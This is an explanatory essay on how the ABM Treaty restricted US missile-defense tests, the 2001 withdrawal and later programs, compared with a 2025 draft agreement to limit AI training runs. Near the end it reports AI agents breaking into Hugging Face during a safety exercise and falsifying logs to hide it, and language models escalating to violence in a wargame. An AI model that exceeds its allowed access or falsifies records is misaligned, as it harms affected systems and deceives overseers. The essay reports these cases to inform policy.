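Levin's committee voted to require congressional approval before the Pentagon spent money on anything that conflicted with the treaty. All the Republicans on the committee opposed the bill, and Bush threatened to veto it. After the September 11 attacks, the Democrats moved the requirement into a separate bill to avoid a fight with a wartime president, and Congress never enacted it. So when Bush decided whether to stay in the treaty, he faced no funding limit of the kind that had restrained Reagan.

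### The radar tests of October 2001

By the summer of 2001 the Pentagon had attempted four interceptions, all following the same plan. A target missile flew about 7,500 kilometers from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward Kwajalein Atoll and released a mock warhead and a balloon decoy. In the latest tests, a radar on Hawaii followed a beacon on the warhead. A more precise radar at Kwajalein then tracked the objects and guided an interceptor fired from the atoll. Everything that counted as an ABM component was fixed, land-based and located at an agreed test range.

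On October 25 Rumsfeld (2001), in *US Defense Secretary Statement on Missile Defence Tests*, announced that the Pentagon had dropped four activities that "some lawyers could debate" under the treaty. Three of them involved Aegis, the Navy's air-defense system, whose radars sail on cruisers and destroyers. He did not explain the legal problem with each one, but the secret joint definition of 1978 gives a way to compare them:

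| Dropped activity | Whether it met the 1978 definition of a radar test "in an ABM mode" |
|---|---|
| Aegis radar tracks the target missile, October 24 | Probably, since an ABM radar would track the same missile for an interceptor |
| Aegis radar tracks the interceptor, October 24 | Probably not, since the ship would not guide the interceptor |
| A radar at Vandenberg tracks the target missile, October 24 | Probably, unless it counted as an instrumentation radar |
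| Aegis radar tracks a Titan II rocket launching a satellite, November 14 | Probably not, since the launch involved no interceptor |

Article V raised a separate problem because it banned sea-based components. But the Pentagon had reported that March that the Aegis radar could not detect and track strategic missiles far enough away to support intercepting them. By the Pentagon's reasoning in the 1980s, a radar that weak would not have counted as a component. Officials who wanted to test while staying in the treaty had treated doubtful cases as permitted, while Rumsfeld, who wanted to set the treaty aside, treated them as prohibited.

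Rumsfeld's announcement also left out the Pentagon's statement on October 5 that it was postponing the October 24 test to do more work on the kill vehicle, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Test Charade* (2001) pointed out. When a reporter suggested that his account had been incomplete, he replied, "Well, if it was, I'm sorry," and added that the important thing was that the ship's radar would not take part.

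It is unclear what the radar would have contributed. A spokesman told Boese, in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty*, that testers wanted to "see what the radar can do". Planners had added it after scheduling the interception test, and Carnegie reported that many experts suspected them of wanting to force a decision on the treaty. The test went ahead on December 3 without the ship, and the interceptor hit its target. The treaty did keep the Pentagon from collecting some radar data, which might have been useful for a future sea-based defense.

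### Silos that could not be used for testing

The proposed test site in Alaska raised a more serious legal problem. The Pentagon wanted to build five interceptor silos at Fort Greely by 2004, with two more on Kodiak Island and better radars and communications elsewhere. It said the site would make tests more realistic and could serve as an "emergency defense" against a few missiles from northeast Asia.

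Gronlund and Wright, two physicists at the Union of Concerned Scientists, examined the plan in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*. They explained that the treaty did not prohibit a new test range as such. Under the 1978 statement, the United States only had to notify Russia within 30 days of starting construction. The plan would also have stayed within the limit of 15 test launchers, with a total of nine silos in Alaska and at Kwajalein.

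The Pentagon could not fire test interceptors from Fort Greely, which lies inland, because its safety rules did not allow the missiles to fly over populated areas. Patricia Sanders, a senior official in the program, told the Senate that the silos would still let engineers check the layout of an interceptor field, rehearse maintenance, test communications and see how rocket fuel aged in the cold. Gronlund and Wright replied that these were steps toward opening a working site. Testing the fuel, for example, did not require five silos. They concluded that Fort Greely would be a small deployment that violated the treaty, and Russia agreed.

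They also argued that the Pentagon could have corrected two faults in the tests at Kwajalein that Philip Coyle, then its chief of operational testing, had criticized in 2000: the defense was given too much information in advance, and the decoys were unrealistic. The Pentagon could also have sent the interceptor in different directions, or up to about 1,800 kilometers from the atoll instead of 700, and kept the collision in view of the radar there.

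The rocket did the most to make the tests unrealistic. The tests used a substitute that reached about 2.2 kilometers per second, while the planned interceptor was supposed to reach 7 or 8. As a result, the kill vehicle and the warhead approached each other at 7.4 kilometers per second instead of about 12. To fix this, the engineers needed to finish the faster rocket rather than get a new launch site, and the treaty allowed them to test that rocket from a fixed silo.

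Kodiak would have been fairly useful for one kind of test, in which an interceptor flies a long way and approaches the warhead partly from behind. The United States could probably have used it without leaving the treaty by declaring it a test range. The other Alaska site was illegal under the treaty and nearly useless for flight tests, but the Pentagon planned to start construction there first, in the spring or summer of 2002. Gronlund and Wright calculated that Bush would have to give notice of withdrawal the preceding fall or winter for this to be legal.

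### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* gave the treaty an unlimited duration but let either country withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The country had to give six months' notice and state what the events were.

A country that wanted to withdraw decided for itself whether events were extraordinary enough to justify it. Neither the other party nor the Standing Consultative Commission had to agree. Having to give reasons still had some effect, because the government had to defend its decision in public and the other side had six months to respond or bargain.

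American officials had read the withdrawal clause broadly from the start. In May 1972 Gerard Smith told the Soviet delegation that if the two countries failed to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy and the United States would have a basis for withdrawal. By that standard, a failure to reach an agreement could count as an "extraordinary event".

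Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, says that since 1972 "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. It says some of them were prepared to use these weapons against the United States, as had "recently been demonstrated", and that a number of states, which it does not name, were developing long-range missiles.

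The reference to recent events was presumably to September 11, but those attackers used airliners, so the attacks were a weak reason for leaving a treaty about missiles. The spread of long-range missiles fitted Article XV better, though it had been going on for decades and was extraordinary only in a loose sense.

In his remarks that morning, Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to develop defenses. The notice went further, saying the United States had to "develop, test, and deploy" them to protect its own territory, its forces abroad, and its friends and allies. Article I prohibited a nationwide defense, and Article IX prohibited either country from deploying ABM components abroad or transferring them to allies. Bush therefore could not have carried out this policy under the treaty, even if Russia had approved every test the Pentagon wanted.

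The State Department sent the same notice to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although the memorandum that would have made them parties had never taken effect. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress to end a treaty. A federal judge dismissed the case without deciding that question. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and construction workers broke ground at Fort Greely the same month.

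### Whether the tests required withdrawal

Bush administration officials said their plans conflicted most immediately with the treaty's bans on testing. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told the Senate that the treaty's "very purpose" was to stop the United States from developing the defenses it needed, according to International Information Programs' *Wolfowitz Urges Support of Congress for Missile Defense* (2001). He also warned Congress not to let Russia believe it had a veto over the missile defense program.

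He was right that the treaty blocked some important tests completely. No easily defensible reading of it would have let the Pentagon fire an interceptor from a ship at a long-range missile, or test an interceptor in orbit. Making such a test legal would have meant removing the part that made it worth doing. Asking for permission test by test would also have given Russia some influence over the design of American weapons.

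But few of these tests were imminent in 2001. The Arms Control Association said that the existing ship-based and airborne programs were legal because they were meant for shorter-range missiles. They would have broken the treaty only when engineers began to adapt them for strategic missiles or test them against long-range targets. The Pentagon's compliance group reported a possible conflict with the treaty in July, but a spokesman described its findings as "very tentative", according to International Information Programs' *Defense Department Report on Missile Testing, Iraq* (2001).

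As the Arms Control Association points out, the administration also never proposed amendments in its talks with Russia about the treaty. During his campaign, Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments and to withdraw only if it refused. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had refused to scrap the treaty but had hinted that he might accept changes. As late as that fall, Levin thought the two presidents could agree to modify it.

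Clinton's experience suggests that Russia might have refused an amendment allowing tests at sea and in the air. But Clinton had asked to deploy a national defense, and an amendment that kept the limits on deployment would have been a smaller request. It would have given the Pentagon several years of test results before anyone had to decide whether to build. It would also have shortened the warning time that Article V was meant to protect, so Russia would have had reason to ask for something in return.

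The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow version of the administration's case. The treaty ruled out the system the administration wanted to deploy, but the tests planned for the next year or so could have gone ahead with small changes.

### How Russia responded

Putin answered within hours in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001). He accepted that the treaty gave the United States a right to leave, but called the decision "a mistake". He said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long had weapons that could get through missile defenses. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that the decision did not threaten Russia's security.

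The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had not entered into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, the weapons McNamara had expected a missile defense to encourage. Russia was now free to keep them, but it did not begin a rapid buildup. In May 2002 Bush and Putin had signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and a 2010 treaty lowered the limit further.

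Supporters of the withdrawal took this as vindication. The Washington Times (2012) published an opinion piece on the tenth anniversary saying that, despite dire predictions, "the sky didn't fall". But in March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons, including a warhead that glides and maneuvers toward its target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal and the missile defenses that followed.

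Russia may have wanted its new weapons anyway and preferred to blame the United States for them. Soviet engineers had been working on gliding warheads since the 1980s, when their concern was SDI. Still, the new weapons had features that make most sense against an opponent with missile defenses. The American response fit the pattern McNamara had described, in which each side builds weapons to counter the other's. By April 2026, the head of Golden Dome, the newest American program, was telling Congress that the country needed better defenses because its adversaries were building missiles "designed to evade or overwhelm" the existing ones, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

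### The ground-based system

The Pentagon declared the Alaskan system active in 2004, before it had tested the final version of the interceptor against a target. The system now has a total of 44 interceptors at Fort Greely and Vandenberg.

The test record did not clearly improve after the United States left the treaty. From October 1999 until the withdrawal took effect, the Pentagon attempted six interceptions and succeeded in four. From then until December 2023 it attempted fourteen and succeeded in eight, not counting a 2007 test in which the target missile failed. The later tests used the real rocket and were generally harder, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But several of the failures were not caused by difficult targets. In December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo.

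Some of the tests Coyle had wanted in 2000 also didn't happen for many years. The Pentagon first fired two interceptors at a single target in March 2019. Gronlund and Wright had recommended a second silo at Kwajalein for this kind of test, and the treaty would have allowed that silo.

The treaty had prevented the United States from deploying the ground-based system in Alaska and defending the whole country, but engineers could still learn whether the interceptor worked. It hit its target in 12 of 20 attempts, most of them made with advance knowledge of the target, so a commander would have to fire several interceptors at each warhead. At four per warhead, the system's 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads.

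### Interceptors on ships

Article V of the treaty had barred the Navy from testing a sea-based interceptor against an intercontinental missile, a test that later proved valuable. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor made its first successful interception in January 2002, while the treaty was still in force. That test was legal because the target was a shorter-range missile.

On November 16, 2020, the Pentagon launched a target representing an intercontinental missile from Kwajalein toward the ocean northeast of Hawaii. The destroyer USS John Finn received tracking data from sensors elsewhere, launched an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor and destroyed the target. The test showed that a ship built mainly for other purposes could intercept a strategic missile, a capability the negotiators of 1972 had wanted to rule out. One success against a known target does not establish how reliable the weapon would be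 in a war.

The United States had been free to try this since 2002, more than 18 years earlier, but most of the delay was due to engineering. Earlier versions of the SM-3 interceptor were too slow, and the faster Block IIA, which is wider and carries more fuel, did not fly until 2015.

The treaty may still have affected the interceptor's design. Critics of the 1997 agreements had expected American officials to keep naval interceptors slow to avoid disputes with Russia, and the Navy would have had less reason to pay for a faster one if it could never legally fire it at a strategic missile. The test record doesn't show how much earlier such an interceptor would have appeared without the treaty.

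In 2001, Rumsfeld gave up the chance to see how an Aegis radar would perform against a long-range target. In 2020, the ship relied on other sensors for its tracking data, as one would expect given the Pentagon's doubts about the radar's range.

### Lasers in the air and in space

The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 with a large chemical laser that fired through a turret in its nose. The Air Force started the program in 1996 to destroy shorter-range missiles as they rose. On February 11, 2010, it shot down a short-range missile off California. Two more attempts that year failed, and the Pentagon canceled the program in December 2011 after spending about $5 billion.

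The treaty had little to do with this. The aircraft was not ready to fire at any missile until years after 2002, and its targets were of a kind that the treaty allowed theater defenses to intercept. The real difficulty was the laser's short range. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress in 2009 that the aircraft would have to circle inside the enemy's airspace, and that a useful weapon needed a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. Because a beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, a laser 25 times as powerful can do the same damage at five times the range, if one ignores the air's effect on the beam.

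Plans for a laser in orbit ended sooner. Boese reports in *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs* that in January 2002 the CBO estimated a system of space-based lasers would cost roughly $56 billion to $68 billion through 2025. Congress had just cut most of the money for an experimental space-based laser, a successor to the Zenith Star project of the 1980s, and the Pentagon closed the project's office later that year. The Pentagon's lawyers had spent years defending the right to test such a laser, but there was no longer funding for the test by the time it was undoubtedly legal.

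### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit on January 27, 2025, when he ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack, including those from Russia and China. He soon named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years.

The program's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion and extended the schedule to 2035. In September 2026 he described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first would connect existing systems by 2028 to protect against an attack by a smaller country or a surprise strike on American leaders, which is a much smaller task than the one in Trump's order. The second would add lasers and other new technologies by 2035.

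The space-based interceptors are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The Space Force gave 12 companies agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in total to build prototypes, and is running the work as a contest with four milestones. The first milestone required ground tests of propulsion and of data flow from sensors to interceptors. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed.

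A less favorable Bloomberg report, relayed by Interfax-Ukraine, says the Pentagon removed SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control the satellites, and two more from the group working on launching interceptors from a spacecraft, because they had failed the first stage. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the companies held 20 separate agreements and did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly were among those still competing.

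For the second milestone, companies will have to fly their interceptors to a chosen point in space. These flights are due to begin in 2027. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will receive another $40 million.

The ABM Treaty's ban on development began with field tests, so it would have allowed the ground tests of 2026 but not the flights of 2027. More than 24 years after the United States withdrew, its program for space-based interceptors had still not passed the point where the treaty would have stopped it.

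Much of this delay comes from physics. An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to start nearby. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes and spend most of that time too far away to intercept a given missile, so a country needs many of them in orbit to keep enough in range at any moment. The CBO estimated in May 2026 that engaging 10 missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites.

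The satellites would also wear out quickly. They would have to fly at an altitude of 300 to 500 kilometers, where there is still enough air to slow them down, and the CBO assumed they would last five years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* gives an assumed price of $22 million each. Over 20 years the country would have to buy the whole constellation four times:

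4 × 7,800 × $22 million ≈ $686 billion

That is most of the roughly $720 billion the CBO expects it will cost to develop, deploy and maintain this layer. Defending against an opponent that could launch 20 missiles at once from the same area would require roughly twice as many satellites. The defender would have to spend around $70 billion for each added missile, far more than the missile itself would cost.

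The CBO estimated that a complete system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Without the space-based interceptors, it would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Even the full system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Guetlein says the CBO is pricing something he does not intend to build. The CBO partly agrees, describing its figure as "one illustrative approach" and not an estimate of a specific government plan, according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The two totals also cover different periods. But the Pentagon has refused to give the CBO the briefings it would need to estimate the cost of the actual design, so outsiders can't tell whether Guetlein has found a cheaper way to provide the same defense or has chosen to provide less.

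Funding was also uncertain in late 2026. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome as of April, and Trump had asked for about $18 billion more through a special budget bill that Senate leaders thought unlikely to pass. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee worried that the program might not get enough money. Guetlein has not committed to putting weapons in orbit. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he told Congress he did not yet know whether the interceptors could be built cheaply in large numbers, and that "if we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production."

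## Where an AI agreement could draw its line: research, training, testing or use

A space-based interceptor has to be tested in flight before anyone can rely on it, and the ABM Treaty's ban on development applied from that stage onward. An AI model needs no comparable test outside the computers that produce it, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it has to watch for something other than flight tests.

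### What outsiders can see at each stage

Work on a new model starts with research, in which engineers devise methods and try them in small experiments. Other countries learn about this research mainly from published papers, conference talks and hiring, and a company can stop publishing at any time.

Next, during the training run, thousands of specialized chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually add post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. They evaluate what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously, then put it to use. Engineers call running a trained model "inference".

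Training is the easiest of these stages to notice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is complete. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a data center with the computing capacity of more than 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, usually has features a satellite could find: a large site, electrical substations and a recognizable pattern of heat.

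A satellite image of the building does not show what the chips inside are computing. The length of a training run depends on the number of operations, C, the number of chips, N, and the speed of each chip, r:

t = C / (N × r)

An H100 chip running 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues used that rate to calculate how long it would take to reach two thresholds in their proposal, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They also judged how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The electricity figures below assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling.

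| H100s | Electricity | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | Difficult |

The sites that are easiest to find can finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations within hours, probably before anyone outside notices a change. Small clusters need months or years but are much easier to hide. A limit on training therefore requires governments to know where the chips are and have some way to see what happens inside the buildings.

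Evaluation and use reveal even less, because a company tests a model on the same kind of chips that serve its customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research group CNAS, likewise notes that a finished missile or vehicle with advanced software may look exactly like one without it.

Arms inspectors have sometimes used instruments to distinguish banned weapons from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's parameters do, but their methods can't yet give conclusive evidence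 of how the model will behave.

### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking) until researchers know how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

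The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would first have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

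By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies have published the parameters of many such models, so no government could recall every copy. The draft would let people keep using them but would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other countries scrap dozens of large warships.

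They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The number of operations used in training is a rough substitute that a developer can estimate in advance.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Each country would register its clusters and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

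New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Older chips would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Countries would have 120 days under the draft to move every covered cluster into declared facilities, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take two years.

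Inspectors at the declared facilities could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference, so a slow network would let a company run an old model but make it very hard to train a new one.

The draft restricts research as well as training. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability,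 so a limit on computation alone would slowly stop working.

Inspectors can't observe ideas directly, so they would have to monitor researchers. The draft suggests interviewing them, keeping track of where they work, placing auditors in some organizations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Tracking a group of that size seems possible, though very intrusive. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

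The draft is least specific about military and intelligence data centers. It covers them but allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may want no monitoring and that other countries may consider special treatment unfair. They leave the details for the Executive Council and the agencies concerned to negotiate later.

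A government that suspected a secret military project could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Executive Council approved it by consensus, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. As written, the consensus rule would let China and the United States veto inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to watch the other with satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position under the ABM Treaty, which gave neither a right to inspect the other's territory.

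Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, does not have this veto. It appears on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would let a council of 15 countries order an inspection by majority vote. That would make cheating riskier, but it would also make the treaty harder for the United States and China to accept. In other respects this version is more lenient. Its Article IV would let a developer start a medium-sized training run if the inspecting agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

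### How the draft compares with the ABM Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent only for their draft's rule that countries may watch each other with satellites and must not interfere. Others mention the treaty more generally. CNAS counts it among the agreements that succeeded "at least temporarily" and notes that it needed only two parties. Fujimoto and Benz list it with other treaties that limited destabilizing weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, includes it in a review of how governments checked compliance, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the American notice of withdrawal. The closer comparison that follows is an inference from the treaty and the draft, not a claim by Scher and colleagues.

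| Stage | ABM Treaty, space-based defenses (narrow reading) | Draft agreement, general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Banned or monitored if it advances general abilities |
| Building | Allowed in a laboratory | Small runs allowed, medium runs with approval, large runs banned |
| Testing | Banned in the field | Allowed, and the technical body may require it |
| Use | Banned | Existing models allowed on monitored chips |

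The ABM Treaty became stricter as a weapon got closer to deployment, while the draft is strictest at the beginning. This difference makes sense. A country that had tested an interceptor still had to build and deploy it, which gave its rival some warning. A trained model is already complete, and its owner can copy it. Daley warns that a monitoring system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects an illegal run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

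Both agreements are meant to stop work at a stage that outsiders can check. A missile test involved a launch, a target and radar signals that outsiders could detect, but an illegal training run could take place in the same building as a hundred legal ones. Checking it from outside would be more like judging the power of the laser at Sary Shagan, which American officials greatly overestimated until visitors went in. The draft therefore needs on-site inspectors, which the ABM Treaty did not have.

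Like the treaty, the draft also allows some work at declared sites. The treaty permitted tests at agreed ranges but capped the number of launchers there at 15, far too few to defend a country. The draft doesn't cap the number of chips at a declared site, so a country that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could cross the upper threshold within three hours. The council could limit how many new chips factories make each year, but that would do little about the chips already installed. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought the benefits of using existing AI were worth having less warning if a country broke the agreement.

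The ABM Treaty restricted one mission, stopping strategic missiles in flight, yet governments argued for years over which lasers and telescopes could perform it. General-purpose AI has no single mission that a treaty could name. CNAS thinks a promise of "no AI" would be as hard to apply as a promise of "no industrialization" in the 19th century. A numerical threshold avoids some of this trouble, as the limit on radar power did in 1972. But the draft's rules on research still depend on wording, because someone would have to decide which work would "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The draft gives that decision to a technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes, so the two governments would at least not have to negotiate every case from scratch.

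SDI's managers could legally test a sensor and an interceptor separately, even though testing them together would have broken the treaty. Small groups of chips raise a similar problem. Ten clusters of 16 H100s would each fall just within the draft's limit for unmonitored chips. If they could work together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 73 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same task. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites. Such training is harder to police than a combined missile-defense test, because engineers can link computers without launching anything. The clusters might also belong to different companies in different countries, and inspectors would have to work out who was responsible for the training run.

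The treaty's rules on air defenses dealt with systems built for one purpose and tested for another. By 1985 the two governments had reduced much of that problem to whether an air-defense radar was operating while a missile flew. No equally simple check exists for a commercial AI model, because its developer could try it on military planning in an afternoon, using the same chips as before. CNAS points out that a country could also change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors left. The draft avoids having to tell civilian models from military ones by applying the same limit to all training, so it would restrict a chatbot as tightly as a system for choosing targets.

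### Whether military powers would accept such limits

The ABM Treaty shows that two hostile military powers can agree to limit a weapon before it is ready, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Both countries had doubts about the defenses they were building, both could continue laboratory work, and the treaty allowed tests of the fixed lasers that Nixon's administration wanted to develop.

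The draft AI agreement offers few such comforts. It would stop both countries from improving a technology they badly want, and it would restrict their laboratories too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Christopher McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a discussion that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither country has much reason to stop in that situation. CNAS considers military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon.

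Daley argues that some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons, and that the country leading an AI race would have little reason to sign an agreement if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. In 1972 Laird and Packard also expected an American lead in missile defense, but they could not get the money to exploit it. Congress has less power to limit AI by withholding money, because private companies pay for much of the work. It would have to pass a law restricting those companies, which is harder than leaving a program out of the defense budget.

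Scher and colleagues answer that winning the AI race is worthless if the AI kills everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade governments to stop. The argument is sound for a government that accepts that estimate, but they concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. They also expect some people to support a halt for other reasons, such as concern about unemployment or the misuse of AI. The ABM Treaty also had supporters with differing motives.

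The amount of inspection needed is another obstacle. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Baker is more hopeful. He found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although an undiscovered violation would not appear in that record. These systems all followed weaker ones, so he suggests starting with limited checks on AI chips and expanding them later.

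### Limiting military uses or limiting training

Many arms control specialists would leave training alone and restrict how armed forces use AI. CNAS thinks a ban on every military application is probably impossible, since armies will use AI for maintenance and office work as well as for weapons. It recommends looking for specific uses that governments consider especially dangerous. States did something similar with lasers, banning only those meant to blind people permanently.

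Limits on use deal with harm that AI may already be doing. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike on February 28, 2026, that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. According to a press investigation they cite, an AI system used by the Pentagon had relied on old data that still listed the school as part of a military compound. A limit on training would probably not have prevented this, because the problem was the data. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not have prevented it either, since people were involved in the decision. A rule about how officers check a computer's recommendations would have been more relevant.

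Fujimoto and Benz worry about escalation, citing an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most of them, in rare cases, resorted to violence or nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common, and a simulation can't show what a real government would do with such advice. But the results are a good reason to keep these models away from decisions about nuclear weapons.

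Wan and colleagues suggest that willing countries negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers. They point to the convention on cluster munitions, which 111 countries signed, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not give Washington or Beijing any assurance about the other.

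It is also hard to check how armed forces use software. CNAS suggests restricting things that others can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only those that choose their own targets. Governments could also agree on how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels. But other countries would still be unable to tell whether a government was secretly using AI in nuclear command. Limits on use might also fail in wartime, since states often abandoned limits on submarines and bombers once a war had started.

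One reason to limit training is that a model could be dangerous before anyone gives it a military job. There is now some evidence for this. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. No army was using the agents, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied, but the draft's limit on training would cover any new model of that size.

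The same incident exposes a weakness in the draft, which allows people to keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable in August 2025, when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that governments that waited until models were dangerous to run would also have to monitor inference, which would be much more invasive.

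Monitoring data centers would create military risks even if every country obeyed the rules. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites its intelligence agencies use. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the other side becomes less certain about compliance, and politicians then demand more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

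Daley therefore examines a more modest arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. This would give some of the warning that the ABM Treaty was meant to provide, but it would do nothing to prevent a dangerous model. He also considers it temporary, because developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computation during use, with no new training run to declare.

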